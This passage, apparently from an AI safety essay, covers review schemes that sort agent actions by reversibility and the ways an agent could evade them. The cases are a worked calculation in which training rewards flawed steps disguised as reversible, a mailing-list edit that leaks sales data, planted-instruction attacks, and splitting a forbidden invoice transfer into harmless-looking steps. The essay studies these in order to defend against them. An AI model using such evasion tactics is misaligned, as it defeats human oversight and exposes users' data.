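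Labelling each tool as reversible or irreversible may also be too simple. Closing a browser tab, for example, may lose an unsaved draft. In tests, reopening the tab recovered plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it did not recover text from a more elaborate editor in any of the three. It is safer to treat an action as irreversible until the system has confirmed that it can restore the earlier state. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that works out how to undo a proposed action and shows the user the steps before they approve the action.

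A strong optimiser would have a reason to get its actions into a lighter class if they receive less careful review there. Suppose a flawed step scores 0.9 when the reviewer misses the flaw and 0.1 when they find it, and an honest step scores 0.7. If reviewers find 80% of flaws in held actions, the flawed step averages

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

If reviewers find only 20% of flaws in the lighter class, a flawed step scores 0.74 there on average. Training then favours the flawed step over the honest one, but only if the agent can make the flawed step look reversible.

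An agent could add a competitor's address to a mailing list. Anyone can undo that edit until midnight, when the company's software emails the sales figures to everyone on the list. Even reading a web page can leak information, because the web address the agent requests may contain private data. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 29 recorded attacks on agents, it would have held the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for the rule of asking before any change. The scheme would have held the extra 11 because it treats reading a web page as a possible leak. The attackers had planted instructions for the agents to follow, so this result doesn't show how the scheme would perform against an agent that had learned to get around it.

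An agent can also divide a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send summary totals, but not the underlying invoices, to an auditor. The agent copies the invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The copying is reversible, and the user has approved the recipient. The reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to recognise the problem.

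Myopic training helps here, because the agent gets no credit at the copying step for making the later email easier to approve. It doesn't help with the mailing list, where a single edit produces the whole effect. Developers could reduce the advantage of the lighter class by giving a random share of its actions the same careful review as held ones, without telling the agent which. In the example above, the flawed step would lose its advantage if about one in ten of these actions got that review. But reviewers would have to find flaws in those edits as often as they do in held actions, so they would need to consider what happens at midnight.
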